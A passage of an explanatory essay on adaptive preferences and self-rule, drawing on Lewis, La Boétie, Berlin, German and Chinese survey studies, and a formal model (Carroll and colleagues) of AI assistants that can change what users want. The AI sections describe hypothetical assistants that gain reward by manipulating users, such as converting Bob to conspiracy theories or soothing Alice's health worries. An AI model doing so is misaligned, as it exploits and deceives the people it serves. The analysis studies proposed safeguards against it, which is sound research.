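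To show that, a critic has to say that a life without other living things lacks something good, whether or not anyone minds. The differences between selves and generations don't affect this complaint, because it concerns what people have, not how they came to want it. But like Khader's test, it requires a good other than preference satisfaction, and Barnes's warning about outsiders' judgements applies to it too. The people of the plastic world can't correct Barry, because he imagined them.

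### Lewis on power over later people

Thirty years before Krieger's article, C. S. Lewis treated the shaping of later generations as a question of power. In *The Abolition of Man*, he examined the boast that humanity was conquering nature, using the aeroplane, the wireless and contraception as examples. People who pay to fly gain no power themselves, since the aircraft's owner can refuse to carry them, and aircraft can also bomb them. Contraception lets people living now decide who will exist later. Lewis concluded that what we call human power over nature is the power of some people over others, with nature as the tool.

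Lewis then extended his argument across generations. Each generation has some power over the next, and limits the power of earlier ones by rebelling against tradition. If one generation learned to give its descendants whatever character it pleased, everyone born later would be weaker, however good their machines were, because their ancestors would already have decided how they would use those machines. Even in the dominant generation, a small group, whom Lewis called the Conditioners, would make the decisions.

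The obvious reply is that parents and teachers have always shaped children's values, and that a child whom nobody influenced would not grow up free or even able to speak. Lewis agreed that educators had always tried to do this, but he thought the Conditioners would differ in two ways. They would have techniques that worked, whereas earlier educators had mostly failed, which he credited to the stubbornness of mothers, nurses and children. They would also choose which values to produce without being bound by any of them, while earlier educators had passed on values they believed bound them too, much as grown birds teach young birds to fly.

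The point about technique is a matter of degree, but degree can matter, since a daughter who can come to reject what her parents taught her is in a different position from one who cannot. The contrast about shared values is less clear than Lewis suggests. Immigrant parents often raise their children in a language and customs they barely know themselves, and few people would call them Conditioners. But shared values do protect pupils in one way, because someone who has learned honesty from her teachers can notice when they lie to her. A taste for plastic trees, taught because it is cheap to satisfy, gives children no standard for criticising the people who taught it.

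Lewis also argued that the Conditioners would have no reason to choose one set of values over another. Since they could manufacture a sense of duty, they could not appeal to duty in deciding what to manufacture, and would have only their own impulses to guide them. A planner who holds a preference view could answer that her principle is to produce the wants the world can best satisfy. Lewis would say that she had kept one of the old values. Her principle would also lead her towards Zinke's machine.

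Lewis's complaint about power is harder to state on a preference view. If the people the Conditioners shaped do not mind their subjection, it frustrates none of their preferences. A preference view can count it as bad only if somebody else objects or if it leads to something that people do mind. Lewis would not have accepted that limit. He thought the conditioned might well be happy but would no longer be fully human.

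### What people take as normal

People's standards can change without anyone planning it. In a one-page 1995 essay on what he called shifting baselines, Daniel Pauly suggested that each generation of his fellow fisheries scientists treats the stocks it saw at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts with fewer fish and a lower standard, so nobody notices the full decline.

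The psychologist Peter Kahn described something similar in children and called it environmental generational amnesia. He and his colleagues interviewed children in Houston, Texas, one of the most polluted cities in the United States. Many understood what air pollution was but did not think Houston had it. They seem to have taken the air they grew up with to be normal.

A survey published in 2005 tested Pauly's idea on 108 fishers of three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. When asked which species had once been plentiful but were now depleted, old fishers named five times as many as young ones. On their best fishing days, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large reef fish, as young fishers had. Few young fishers realised that large species had ever been common, though people who remembered that time were still alive.

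Some of the difference in best catches is to be expected, because older fishers have had more days to set a record and people may exaggerate their greatest triumphs. But a gap as large as 25 to 1 is hard to explain that way. The nature that older people remember was not always untouched. Indigenous peoples have tended many landscapes and waters for a very long time, so an earlier baseline may reflect a different way of living with nature rather than an absence of people.

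These findings are mainly about beliefs. A young fisher who thinks large grouper were always rare would presumably be delighted to catch some, so a preference view can already count their disappearance as a loss to him. He doesn't complain because he doesn't know they were once common. The people in Barry's example know that there were once real birds and still don't miss them. Neither the fishers nor the Houston children show that people become indifferent in this way. A marine reserve where the grouper recovered would help to distinguish ignorance from indifference. Young fishers who saw the fish there and wanted them back everywhere had only lacked information, while those who saw them and didn't care would be much more like the people in Barry's example.

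## Whether people stop wanting self-rule when others decide for them

In *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1548 when he was about eighteen, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked why whole nations obey a single ruler who has no power except what they give him. He thought force or deceit explained only how servitude began. The first people to lose their freedom submit because they have to, but those born later "obey without regret", in Harry Kurz's 1942 English translation, and take their situation to be natural.

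### Born under the yoke

La Boétie supports this claim with stories. In one, Lycurgus, the lawgiver of Sparta, raises two dogs from the same litter, one in the kitchen and the other in the fields. When he sets down soup and a hare in the marketplace, the first dog runs to the soup and the second to the hare. La Boétie also imagines people born during a six-month night, who would not want light unless somebody told them about the sun. "One never pines for what he has never known," he writes, and he concludes that we should pity people born into servitude rather than blame them.

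La Boétie holds that human beings are free by nature and that people who grow up in servitude suffer an evil they cannot perceive. Custom, in his view, does not change what is good for them. He imagines newcomers to the world who know nothing of either slavery or freedom, and he has no doubt that they would choose freedom. A defender of a preference view might treat their choice as a guide to everyone's idealised preferences. But the newcomers have had no upbringing, and La Boétie himself argues that upbringing forms most of what people want, so it is hard to see why their preferences should be a guide to everyone else's.

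Another of La Boétie's stories raises the same difficulty. Two Spartans on their way to the Persian king meet Hydarnes, one of his governors, who urges them to enter the king's service. They reply that Hydarnes cannot advise them well, because he has known royal favour but never liberty. Their reply resembles Elster's rule that we should give more weight to people who have experienced both alternatives. But the Spartans had never lived under a despot like the Persian king, so they too had experienced only one alternative. La Boétie admits that they "spoke as they had been trained". If custom explains why subjects accept servitude, it may also explain why free people love freedom, and then neither attitude is evidence of which life is better.

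La Boétie also allows for exceptions. In every nation, he says, a few people feel the yoke and try to shake it off, and they would invent liberty even if it had vanished from the earth. So some people do long for what they have never known, and a preference view has to count their frustration, however few they are. La Boétie also notes that people who love freedom under a tyrant cannot speak openly, so they do not know about one another even if there are many of them. An observer could easily mistake their country for one where hardly anyone wants freedom.

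Rulers can also make subjection pleasant. When the people of Sardis rebelled against Cyrus of Persia, he opened brothels, taverns and public games in the city instead of stationing an army there, and he never had to fight them again. We can't tell from the story whether they stopped wanting independence or just wanted it less than their new amusements. The difference matters on a preference view, because in the second case their preference for independence was still frustrated.

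### Berlin's tyrant

Suppose Cyrus had succeeded completely and the people of Sardis had lost every wish to resist him. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), Isaiah Berlin, a political theorist at Oxford, argues that a ruler who does this has not made his subjects free. He is arguing against a definition he attributes to John Stuart Mill, that a person is free if she can do what she wishes. Under that definition, someone who can't do what she wishes could be freed by removing either the obstacle or the wish. Berlin compares removing the wish to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off and learning to want nothing that requires a leg.

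Stoics and ascetics have tried to free themselves by giving up desires they can't satisfy, a doctrine Berlin calls a sublime form of sour grapes. If freedom means being able to do what one wants, a tyrant could liberate people by conditioning them to give up their original wishes and embrace the life he has designed for them. Berlin agrees that they would feel free, but he thinks the tyrant would have created "the very antithesis of political freedom", so he rejects the definition.

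Berlin instead measures this kind of freedom by how much a person could do without other people stopping her, whether or not she wants to do it. Say a government closes four of a country's ten roads, and Lena wants to travel on three of the closed ones. If the government conditions her to stop wanting to use those three, her frustrated wishes fall from three to zero, but four roads are still closed to her. A person can also be free and frustrated. Berlin says that a man who cannot understand the darker pages of Hegel, though he may very much want to, is not unfree for that reason, since nobody is preventing him.

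Someone who holds a preference view can agree that the subjects of Berlin's tyrant are unfree and still ask why that is bad for them if they don't mind. Berlin's example shows that satisfying people's preferences is different from making them free, but it does not show that freedom is valuable to people who don't want it. For that he relies on Kant's idea that people create their own values, so that anyone who conditions them treats them as material for somebody else's purposes. This is a reason to condemn the tyrant, but it appeals to something other than preference satisfaction. It is also harder to apply when people lose interest in freedom and nobody planned it. Berlin accepts that people can oppress others without intending to, but if nobody set out to shape people's wishes, it isn't obvious that anyone treated them as material.

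Berlin's example also differs from the central case because the tyrant's subjects lack personal freedom, while the great-grandchildren might have most of that freedom and still lack self-rule. Berlin distinguishes how far a government interferes with people from who governs, and he points out that a liberal-minded despot could leave his subjects a large measure of personal freedom. AI-run institutions in 2130 could do the same, letting the great-grandchildren read, say and do almost anything they liked without having any part in government. But Berlin's reasoning still applies, because people who have no say in government do not gain one by losing interest in having it.

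Berlin also warns against arguing, as defenders of self-rule might, that the great-grandchildren's "real" selves want to govern. He thinks we can sometimes say that something would be good for a person even if she doesn't see it. Claiming that she has already chosen it at some deeper level is different and more dangerous, because rulers can use that claim to justify ignoring her actual wishes or bullying her. Anyone who counts the great-grandchildren's idealised preferences should therefore be careful not to present them as wishes they already have.

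### What communism changed in East Germany

Germany offers unusually good evidence on whether a system of government changes what people want. The Allies divided the country in 1945 for reasons unrelated to differences in its people's preferences. East Germans lived under communism until 1990, and East and West Germans have lived under the same system since then. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (2006, final version 2007), Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln compared the two groups using a large household survey.

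The economists used about 11,400 sets of answers from West Germans and 7,000 from East Germans, collected in 1997 and 2002. The survey asked who should be responsible for the financial security of families and of people who are unemployed, ill, old or in need of care. The possible answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces". After adjusting for differences such as age, education, household income and type of work, the economists found that being from the East made a person between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely to favour the state in 1997, depending on the question. This was the opposite of a possibility they had considered, that decades of an intrusive state would turn people against state provision.

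The difference was larger among people who had lived under communism for longer. Among those born after 1975, East Germans were 3 to 11 points more likely than West Germans to favour the state. Among those born in 1930 or earlier, they were 21 to 49 points more likely. This only partly fits La Boétie's account, because the youngest group, who were born into the communist system, showed the smallest difference, and the oldest, who could remember life before it, showed a larger one. The number of years people spent under the system seems to have mattered more than whether they had ever known anything else.

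The difference has several possible explanations. East Germans may have got used to a state that provided for them. They were also more likely to believe that social conditions determine how people's lives go, which was a basic tenet of communist ideology. Some also had a financial motive, since the East was poorer and gained from redistribution. When the economists took transfers between regions into account, the difference shrank by about a quarter.

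A more serious worry is that the two populations would have differed even if communism had changed nobody's mind, because around three million people moved to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked state control may have been more likely to leave. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that individual East Germans should then have kept their views after reunification, but many changed them. Between 1997 and 2002 the difference between East and West fell by 2.3 to 6.9 points. About two thirds of the fall came from individuals changing their minds, and the rest from older people dying and younger ones reaching adulthood.

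Convergence later slowed. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had estimated that, at the earlier pace, the difference would almost disappear within 20 to 40 years of reunification, but when the survey questions were repeated in 2017, East Germans still favoured the state more than West Germans did. Most of the further narrowing since 2002 came from younger people replacing older ones, and those who had answered in all three years showed no significant further convergence. West Germans had also become more favourable to the state, so East Germans were not simply returning to views that West Germans had held all along.

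Parents seem to have passed some of these attitudes on. Among nearly 900 respondents born in the 1990s, those with at least one parent from the East were more likely to favour the state on all five questions, though the difference was statistically significant on only two. Being born in the eastern part of the country made no significant difference after accounting for parents. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a system can influence people who never lived under it.

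None of these questions was about whether people wanted to govern themselves. Someone can want a generous state and also want to vote on how it is run. In 2018, people in the survey who had grown up in East Germany answered questions about their lives there. Roughly a fifth had belonged to the ruling party or worked in sensitive public jobs. Slightly more had done neither and had joined the demonstrations and opposition movements of 1989 and 1990. This second group had opposed the regime but still held some of the views that life under it encouraged. In 1997 they favoured state provision significantly more than West Germans did on four of the five questions.

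People may misremember their political activities after thirty years, especially when the regime they describe has fallen. Even so, the protesters count against La Boétie's generalisation, since most had presumably known no other government. Their preferences about who should support the unemployed had adapted to the system more than their willingness to live under a dictatorship had.

Fuchs-Schündeln and a co-author later found that experience also shapes people's support for democracy, which is closer to a wish for self-rule. But people could support democracy only as a means to prosperity or order, as Heathwood's skier wanted snow only for her trip. To find out, researchers would have to ask survey respondents whether they would still want democracy even if it led to worse decisions.

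### Students who had access to the news and did not read it

East Germans' views changed along with almost everything else in their lives. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) studied a much smaller change by giving university students in Beijing access to the uncensored internet and following them for 18 months. They considered whether censorship is more like George Orwell's *1984*, in which the state hides the truth, or Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which the state keeps people too contented to look for it.

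The experiment ran from 2015 to 2017. Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views* gives the number of students as 1,800, while SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, gives 1,400. Chen and Yang randomly assigned students either to keep using the censored internet or to receive free access to the uncensored one. They also temporarily encouraged some of the students with access to read foreign news. According to a summary by Lantern, an anti-censorship project, this included payments of about $2.50 for quizzes that required visiting the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

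Access led students to seek out politically sensitive information only when it came with encouragement. Lantern reports that the encouragement lasted four months, and its effect continued afterwards. The encouraged students then spent 3.4 minutes a week longer on leading foreign news sites than students who had only received access. By the end of the experiment, 23 percent of the newly exposed students were paying $4.50 a month of their own money to keep the service.

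These results complicate the idea that offering people something shows whether they want it. The students who received only access could have read foreign news but didn't, so lack of choice no longer explained their behaviour. By Elster's criterion, their indifference looked like their own. But similar students, randomly chosen to receive modest payments for a few months, kept reading afterwards. The first group's lack of interest seems to have depended on not knowing what they would find, which is close to La Boétie's claim that people long for something only after they have enjoyed it.

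The payments may also have created a new taste. A person who reads a newspaper every week for money may go on reading it out of habit, as the farm labourer may come to like the city by living there. Some students valued the news enough to pay to keep their access, which is some evidence against this, but more than three quarters of the newly exposed students did not pay. Elster's reversibility test would require taking the service away and checking whether former readers still wanted it months later.

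What students read affected their opinions as well as their habits. Those who received both access and encouragement became more pessimistic about China's economic growth, more sceptical of the government's performance, and more likely to plan to attend graduate school abroad. Lantern reports that the median student moved from the 47th to the 56th percentile on a combined measure of the outcomes. This is a substantial shift for such a small intervention, but students who are sceptical of the government, including those who plan to emigrate, may want a better one without wanting any role in it.

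Students passed some of what they learned to others, but Chen and Yang found that this effect was small. They calculated that China's censorship could survive even if a large number of citizens gained uncensored access, because so few would look for sensitive information or hear about it from others. In an American Economic Association article, Yang said that people who want to weaken censorship have to consider demand for information as well as supply. The experiment involved only students in Beijing, so older or less educated people might have responded differently.

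### From human governments to AI-run institutions

Both studies suggest that the institutions people live under influence their political attitudes and what interests them. The German study also suggests that some of this influence can last for decades and pass from parents to children. Together they make it plausible that living under AI-run institutions could weaken the wish for human self-direction. But neither study measured that wish directly, and neither found a population in which everyone had lost interest in the alternatives. If one person in a hundred in 2130 strongly minded living under AI-run institutions, that would count against the arrangement on a preference view, although the satisfaction of the other ninety-nine might easily outweigh it.

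Recovery may be harder under AI-run institutions than it was in these studies. East Germans' views moved towards those of West Germans after the whole system had changed. The Beijing students could read foreign newspapers because people beyond the censors' reach were still producing them. If AI systems ran most institutions everywhere, people might have no neighbouring society to join and few independent sources of news. East German communism also lasted only 45 years, so the oldest citizens could remember an earlier system when it ended, whereas nobody would remember one after a century of AI-run institutions.

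How well the rulers perform also matters. The Beijing students changed their minds after learning things that made their government look worse. AI-run institutions might have much less to hide. If they kept people healthy and prosperous, and let them read whatever they liked, full information might leave people more satisfied with the arrangement than before. The experiment gives no reason to expect such people to start wanting to govern themselves. The students were reacting to news about how their country was doing, and the great-grandchildren could find the same kind of news reassuring.

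The cases also differ in what people could do if they came to want self-rule again. La Boétie thought that subjects could free themselves without violence by ceasing to obey, because a tyrant depends on them to spy, fight and farm for him. Kulveit and colleagues worry about institutions that no longer depend on people in this way. If AI systems did the work of clerks, soldiers and farmers, a general refusal to cooperate might change very little. People could then want self-rule again without regaining it, and a preference view would have to count their frustration against the arrangement.

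Berlin says that where people agree about the ends of life, only questions about means remain, and "experts or machines" can settle those. If the great-grandchildren all wanted the same things, they would seem to lose little by leaving the decisions to AI systems. But they might agree because the institutions had shaped their wishes, and that would be hard to detect. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln could detect the effect of communism because West Germans had lived without it. If every country had the same kind of AI-run institutions, researchers would have no such comparison group.

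## An AI assistant rewarded for satisfying a user it can change

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. Her two requests conflict much as the Russian nobleman's did, but the assistant may also be able to change what she wants. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might learn that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up content, but the outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

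*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce a mathematical model. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want. Developers usually train a system on one fixed reward function, as if people's preferences never changed. In the paper's model, preferences can change and the AI's own actions can affect them. The paper uses the model to show what an AI would do to earn the highest reward under those conditions.

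### The parts of the model

Time in the model runs in steps, and the number of steps the AI plans for is its horizon, *H*. The model has five parts:

- *States* describe the world outside the person, such as what food Alice has at home.
- *Cognitive states*, written θ, cover everything in the person that affects how she rates things, including her preferences, beliefs and moods.
- *Actions* are what the AI can do at each step. One of them is usually to do nothing.
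- A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state and cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action. It represents the AI's influence on the person.
- A family of *reward functions* contains one for each cognitive state. In slightly simplified notation, *R*(θ, *x*) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to an event *x*, meaning the AI's action together with the states before and after it.

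Each version of the person can score every event, even one that happens while she is in a different cognitive state. For example, this morning's determined Alice and tonight's hungry Alice can both score tonight's burger. To determine the AI's best plan, someone has to decide which versions' scores to add up. Three of the options correspond to counting her present, past or future preferences.

| Scoring rule | Total for the AI to maximise | Whose preferences count |
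|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ *R*(θₜ, *x*ₜ) | present: those she has at each step, about that step |
| Initial | Σ *R*(θ₀, *x*ₜ) | past: those she had at the start, about every step |
| Final | Σ *R*(θ_H, *x*ₜ) | future: those she has at the end, about every step |

Each sum runs over every step from *t* = 0 to *t* = *H* − 1. Real-time scoring follows the concurrence requirement, since it counts a preference only while the person has it. Initial scoring uses the preferences of the person at the start, like the young nobleman, and final scoring uses those of the person looking back at the end.

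Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already use something close to each rule, often without having chosen it. Training a recommender system on clicks as they happen is close to real-time scoring. Training a chatbot on people's comparisons of finished replies is close to final scoring, because a reply may already have swayed the person rating it. Learning a user's preferences once and then training a system to satisfy them is close to initial scoring. These matches hold only under simplifying assumptions about how the training works.

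### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob has no interest in conspiracy theories. At each step, the AI can show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or it can do nothing, in which case he keeps his original outlook or returns to it. His two selves score these actions as follows.

| | AI does nothing | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
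| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob wants never to see this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants to always see it, even if he returns to his old outlook.

Under real-time scoring, showing Bob conspiracy theories scores −100 at the first step, because he still has his original preferences, and 100 at each later step, because by then he likes them. Over *H* steps the total is −100 + 100(*H* − 1), compared with 10*H* for doing nothing. Over two steps, influence scores 0 and doing nothing scores 20. Influence scores higher over three or more steps, with 100 against 30 at three steps and 800 against 100 at ten.

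Making Bob's first score ten times worse than −100, to reflect how bad conversion is for him, only delays the result, because influence still becomes the higher-scoring choice at the thirteenth step. Carroll and colleagues add that if original Bob could exaggerate his score to protect himself, influenced Bob could exaggerate too, and neither would have a reason to stop. Lowering the score also assumes that we can measure both selves on one scale, which was already a difficulty for Pettigrew's averages.

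Real-time scoring can even favour influence that both selves oppose. In another example, a person's original self gives 5 to doing nothing and 0 to influence, while her influenced self gives 25 to doing nothing and 20 to influence. Both would rather the AI did nothing, but the influenced self scores both actions higher, so the AI gains by changing her. Over three steps, it can influence her twice and then do nothing, for a total of 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while leaving her alone throughout scores only 15. Bykvist accepted a similar result when he said that marriage was better for a woman even though she would prefer being single whether or not she married. Carroll and colleagues think the AI should respect a judgement that all of a person's selves share.

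### Judging by Bob's first or last preferences

The other two rules give opposite results for Bob. Suppose the AI plans for three steps and either does nothing throughout or shows him conspiracy theories at every step.

| Scoring rule | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 30 | 100 |
| Initial | 30 | −300 |
| Final | 30 | 300 |

Final scoring gives the AI the strongest reason to convert Bob, because his original objection has no effect on the total. It favours conversion even with a single step, because influenced Bob, looking back, gives 100 to the action that changed him, while original Bob would have given only 10 to being left alone. The main reason to consider this rule is that people are often better judges of their lives in retrospect. But those later judgments are less trustworthy when the AI has chosen the preferences behind them.

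Initial scoring protects Bob only because he starts with an outlook that most readers share. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his preferences, the AI will keep showing him conspiracy theories. Suppose he later doubts them and no longer wants to see any. The AI will show him more until he believes them again, because it still acts on the preferences he had at the start. His change of mind has no lasting effect, so this is lock-in on the scale of one person.

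The same thing can happen without conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot helping someone play the cooking game *Overcooked*. At first the player cares about her score and delivering finished dishes, but she would come to enjoy handling onions if she tried it. A robot that follows her initial preferences has a reason to block her from the onions, even when using one would raise her score.

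Developers could periodically ask people about their preferences again. But if the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will probably say that he wants to stay one. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the separate problem that AI systems change the situations in which people apply their values. When millions of people use AI to write, for example, honesty may require them to say whether a person or a machine wrote something, a question that hardly arose when developers first trained the systems. New data may not help if people still express their preferences in terms that predate these changes.

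Initial scoring does not even guarantee that the AI will leave a person's first preferences alone. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He has not acted on this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he will hate it and rate it −10 at every step. Under initial scoring, the AI still does best by making him a poet and keeping him one, because that is what he wanted at the start.

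In a stranger example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI that follows his initial preferences should frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He will then drink two, as he first wanted, but be anxious and disappointed about missing his new target.

### Planning less far ahead

Under real-time scoring, influencing Bob benefits the AI only from the third step, so developers could try to protect him by having the AI plan only one or two steps ahead. A theorem in the paper partly supports this idea. It applies to cases with finitely many states and no randomness, in which the person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return to the original one after the AI has influenced her. If the average score per step that the AI could get after influencing her exceeds the best average it could get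 without doing so by some fixed margin, then for every long enough horizon, every best plan under real-time scoring includes the influence.

This happens because the assistant gives up a limited amount of reward to influence the user, while the gain repeats at every step. Over a long enough period, the total gain exceeds the loss, however large. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case because he can return to his original outlook, but the same reasoning explains his result, since influencing him eventually yields a reward of 100 a step and leaving him alone yields 10.

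Some influence increases an AI's reward immediately but does harm later. A clickbait headline gets a better reaction than an ordinary news story, but it leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. An AI that plans one step ahead will choose the clickbait, while one that plans further ahead will account for the disillusionment and choose the news. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons. But an AI that plans further ahead might also discover ways to make people addicted.

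It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Suppose a video site's system picks recommendations one at a time, always choosing the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. If the site keeps retraining the system on the results, under idealised conditions the system will end up acting like one that plans whole sessions.

### Five other scoring rules

The remaining rules are meant to prevent unwanted influence more directly. One, natural shifts, scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that time if the AI had done nothing. This allows for ordinary growing up, so it is less likely than initial scoring to hold someone to an outdated wish. But it gives the AI no credit for helping someone develop in ways she would not have alone, and an AI following it would still make Derek a poet, because without its help he would have kept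 wanting to be one.

Constrained real-time scoring counts present preferences but forbids any plan that would make them develop differently than they would have without the AI. This prevents influence on them by definition, but in most of the paper's examples it also prevents the AI from doing anything.

Myopic scoring counts only the person's current reaction to the AI's next action. An AI scored this way would leave original Bob alone but keep feeding conspiracy theories to influenced Bob. Privileged scoring judges everything by the preferences of one self, real or ideal, that someone chooses. That self could be an idealised, fully informed Bob, but working out what he would want is as hard for an AI's developers as it was for philosophers.

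The most ambitious rule, ParetoUD, avoids choosing between selves. It allows a plan only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. From these, it selects a plan that nobody could improve for one self without making it worse for another. In the paper's example of success, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook, Taylor the teacher and the undecided Taylor all agree that staying stuck would be worst, so the AI may encourage either career.

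Each time the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories, original Bob loses 110 compared with being left alone, so he would reject any plan that includes them. Influenced Bob would gain 200 each time, but under this rule a gain to one self can't make up for a loss to another. That leaves doing nothing as the only plan. Influenced Bob would hate that plan, but he can't veto it because the other plans are judged against it.

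The rule becomes stricter as AI becomes more persuasive. Selves that only the AI could bring about also get a veto, so an assistant that could talk Alice into many outlooks would have to satisfy all the resulting selves. Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers should ask whether to build the system if no action passes the rule. That may be right for a system that recommends videos, but doing nothing could be the worst choice for one that reminds people to take their medicine.

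Here is what the AI should do under each rule if it plans at least three steps ahead. At the start, Bob has no interest in conspiracy theories and Derek wants to be a poet.

| Scoring rule | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | convert him | leave him alone |
| Initial | leave him alone | make him a poet |
| Final | convert him | make him a poet until the last step |
| Natural shifts | leave him alone | make him a poet |
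| Constrained real-time | leave him alone | leave him alone |
| Myopic | leave him alone | make him a poet |
| Privileged | depends on the self chosen | depends on the self chosen |
| ParetoUD | leave him alone | leave him alone |

### Why the numbers are not enough

Constrained real-time scoring and ParetoUD look best in this table only because doing nothing is the better choice for both men. Diana's case is less clear. She is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want a nudge, but once she is moving she will be glad of it and will want more. Her scores are the same as Bob's, 10 and −100 before the nudge and −100 and 100 afterwards. Any rule that uses only these numbers must treat the two cases alike, although many people would approve of the trainer and not of the system that converted Bob.

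A defender of a preference view could object that the model's cognitive states combine beliefs with preferences, and that Bob's conversion is largely a change of belief. If the theories are false, influenced Bob might not want to see them once he knew the truth, so his idealised preferences could count against them. Diana has made no such mistake. Carroll and colleagues agree that changes of belief should probably not count as changes of preference, but they doubt that training methods can reliably separate the two.

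All these results are theoretical, based on imaginary people with two or three possible outlooks each and scores the researchers chose to make their points. The examples prove that each rule *can* go wrong, but they do not show how often real assistants change their users or by how much. The model also assumes that we know every self's preferences and how each action would affect them. This makes it a poor guide to practice, but it strengthens the conclusion that more data would not settle which self to obey. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

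### Ammann's test of how the change happened

How Bob and Diana change may explain why people judge their cases differently. Nora Ammann develops this idea in *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of online essays, and in a workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. She argues that human values are malleable, that some changes to them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence these changes. She concludes that developers should make sure their systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

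Her test concerns how a preference changes, not what it becomes. A change is more legitimate the more the person determines it herself, for instance because she can see where it is leading and change course. Two people may both come to love jazz, one legitimately and the other not, and we can tell these cases apart without deciding whether jazz is worth loving.

To apply this test to Bob, we need details that the model omits. Suppose the AI chooses each video because it predicts the video will make him more suspicious, and hides anything that might reassure him. He doesn't know this and would object if he did. The change is then clearly illegitimate. Now suppose he asks for the best arguments for a theory his colleague believes, reads the best replies to them, and is convinced anyway. He has directed this change himself, so Ammann's test would probably allow it, even though he ends up with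 the same beliefs. Similarly, the nudge to Diana looks legitimate if she set up the trainer herself and can ignore it or switch it off.

The test therefore separates cases that the scores could not, but it has no sharp boundary. Nobody chooses all the influences on her values. Antidepressants can change what a person wants without giving her any reason to want it, yet most people see nothing wrong with taking them voluntarily. Her consent seems to explain why, but it means less if she doesn't understand how the drug might affect her.

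Defenders of a preference view also need to explain why self-determination matters. The obvious explanation is that original Bob wants it, since he has a higher-order preference against being changed through hidden manipulation. Carroll and colleagues' reward functions can't represent this preference directly, because they score what the AI does at each step and not the move from one cognitive state to another. The researchers suggest scoring those moves too. But if Bob's objection to manipulation were only one more negative score in a real-time total, enough later satisfaction would outweigh it, as Nora's new wants could in the preference adjustment machine. To protect Bob reliably, the test would have to forbid certain methods however large the gain, and there is no reason to forbid them if only total satisfaction matters.

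Ammann's concern about preventing legitimate change covers more than the lock-in that Bob suffered. She describes George, who asks an AI assistant which hobby to take up. If the assistant considers only the values he already has, or tries to make him more predictable, he is less likely to discover something he would come to value in a new way. This can happen without anyone manipulating him, and he may be happy with the assistant's suggestions.

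On a preference view, this can count as a loss if George wants to keep discovering things, or if the new hobby would have satisfied him more. Otherwise he is like the people who never knew real trees, and Ammann's worry depends on a value that a preference view doesn't include: the freedom to develop one's own values.

### Limits on how far and how fast an AI may change someone

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that developers regulate how preferences develop instead of trying to satisfy a fixed set. They describe preferences as layered, from passing urges through practical goals and a person's sense of identity to general values. They argue that people partly construct their preferences by interacting with the world. Even asking about a preference can affect it. In well-known experiments, people liked a medical treatment better when researchers gave its survival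 rate than when they gave the equivalent death rate. So developers who ask Bob to score the AI's actions may already be influencing his preferences.

Kanwal and Tran want changes in values to meet five conditions. The changes should be coherent, endorsed by the person on reflection, and based on good evidence. Manipulation should be limited, and the process should leave the person more empowered under uncertainty.

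Testing for coherence is little help in Bob's case, since a committed conspiracy theorist may have very coherent values. Reflective endorsement depends on which Bob is reflecting, because the original Bob would reject the change and the influenced Bob would welcome it, much as Friedman's obedient wife endorses the obedience she grew up with. Requiring good evidence is more useful, because it counts against a change that depends on false theories. But it would not help if the AI had used accurate and beautifully made videos to turn him from a keen musician into a keen golfer. Whether Bob is more empowered depends on further facts. If he no longer trusts his doctor or his friends, he probably has fewer good options than before, though he may believe he now understands how the world works.

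*Constructive Alignment* (July 2026) gives a mathematical version of the limit on influence. Developers choose a baseline, an account of how a person's preferences would have developed without that influence, and measure how far the person's actual preferences differ from it at each step. They set a budget, *B*, for the total difference over time and a maximum, δ_max, for the shift in any one step.

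Suppose we measure Bob's distance from his baseline on a scale from 0 (his original outlook) to 1 (full conversion), with a budget of *B* = 5 and a per-step limit of δ_max = 0.5. Converting him in one step would be a shift of 1, which exceeds the limit. If the AI instead moved him by 0.1 at each step, every shift would be within the limit, but his distances from baseline would add up to 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0 = 5.5 by the tenth step. That exceeds the budget, so the AI could not finish converting him this way.

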